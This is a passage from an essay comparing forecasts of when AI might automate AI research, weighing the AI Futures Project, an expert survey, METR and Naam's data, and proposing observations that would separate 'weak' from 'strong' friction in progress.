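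Partly for this reason, the group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The group must then decide what speed-up is enough, rather than what horizon is enough, and the method relies on programmers' productivity, which is hard to measure.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also warns that small changes in acceleration can greatly change the dates, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. The same post reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. That is consistent with his 2018 argument for a slow takeoff, which was about how much weaker systems would achieve first.

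The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its expert panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) expects it in 2047. The survey took place in April and May, before METR's report.

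The forecasts also use different milestones. The institute's AGI has to outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, while the AI Futures Project's researcher only has to be better at AI research. Both forecasts could be right if progress outside AI research met many obstacles. But if an automated researcher appeared in 2027 and soon led to superintelligence, the median expert forecast would be wrong by more than 20 years.

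Naam makes the most direct case for strong friction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. He used little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, because it hadn't published enough detail.

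### What would tell the forecasts apart

Agreeing on today's facts may not be enough to settle the argument. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on a popular podcast. On existential risk, opposing guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. The useful observations are therefore those that would differ depending on whether friction is weak or strong.

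The clearest evidence would be another rise in the pace of progress, since a single doubling fits either view. A rise well above 29 points a year at Anthropic, with training compute growing no faster than before, would favour weak friction. If the pace levelled off or fell back while models did a growing share of the research, that would favour strong friction.

Real research tasks are a better test than benchmarks. If friction is weak, the gap Naam describes should start to close, and METR's staff should begin to find some AI-designed evaluations useful. If models keep setting records on checkable tasks while the gap widens, the remaining work probably depends on judgement or slow feedback from the real world.

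Neither result would show that unintended complexity was responsible, because a shortage of chips could also slow progress. A company could test the complexity objection by improving one model many times and training another from scratch with the same methods and compute. If the repeatedly modified model became steadily harder to improve and the new one didn't, the accumulated changes would be the likely cause.
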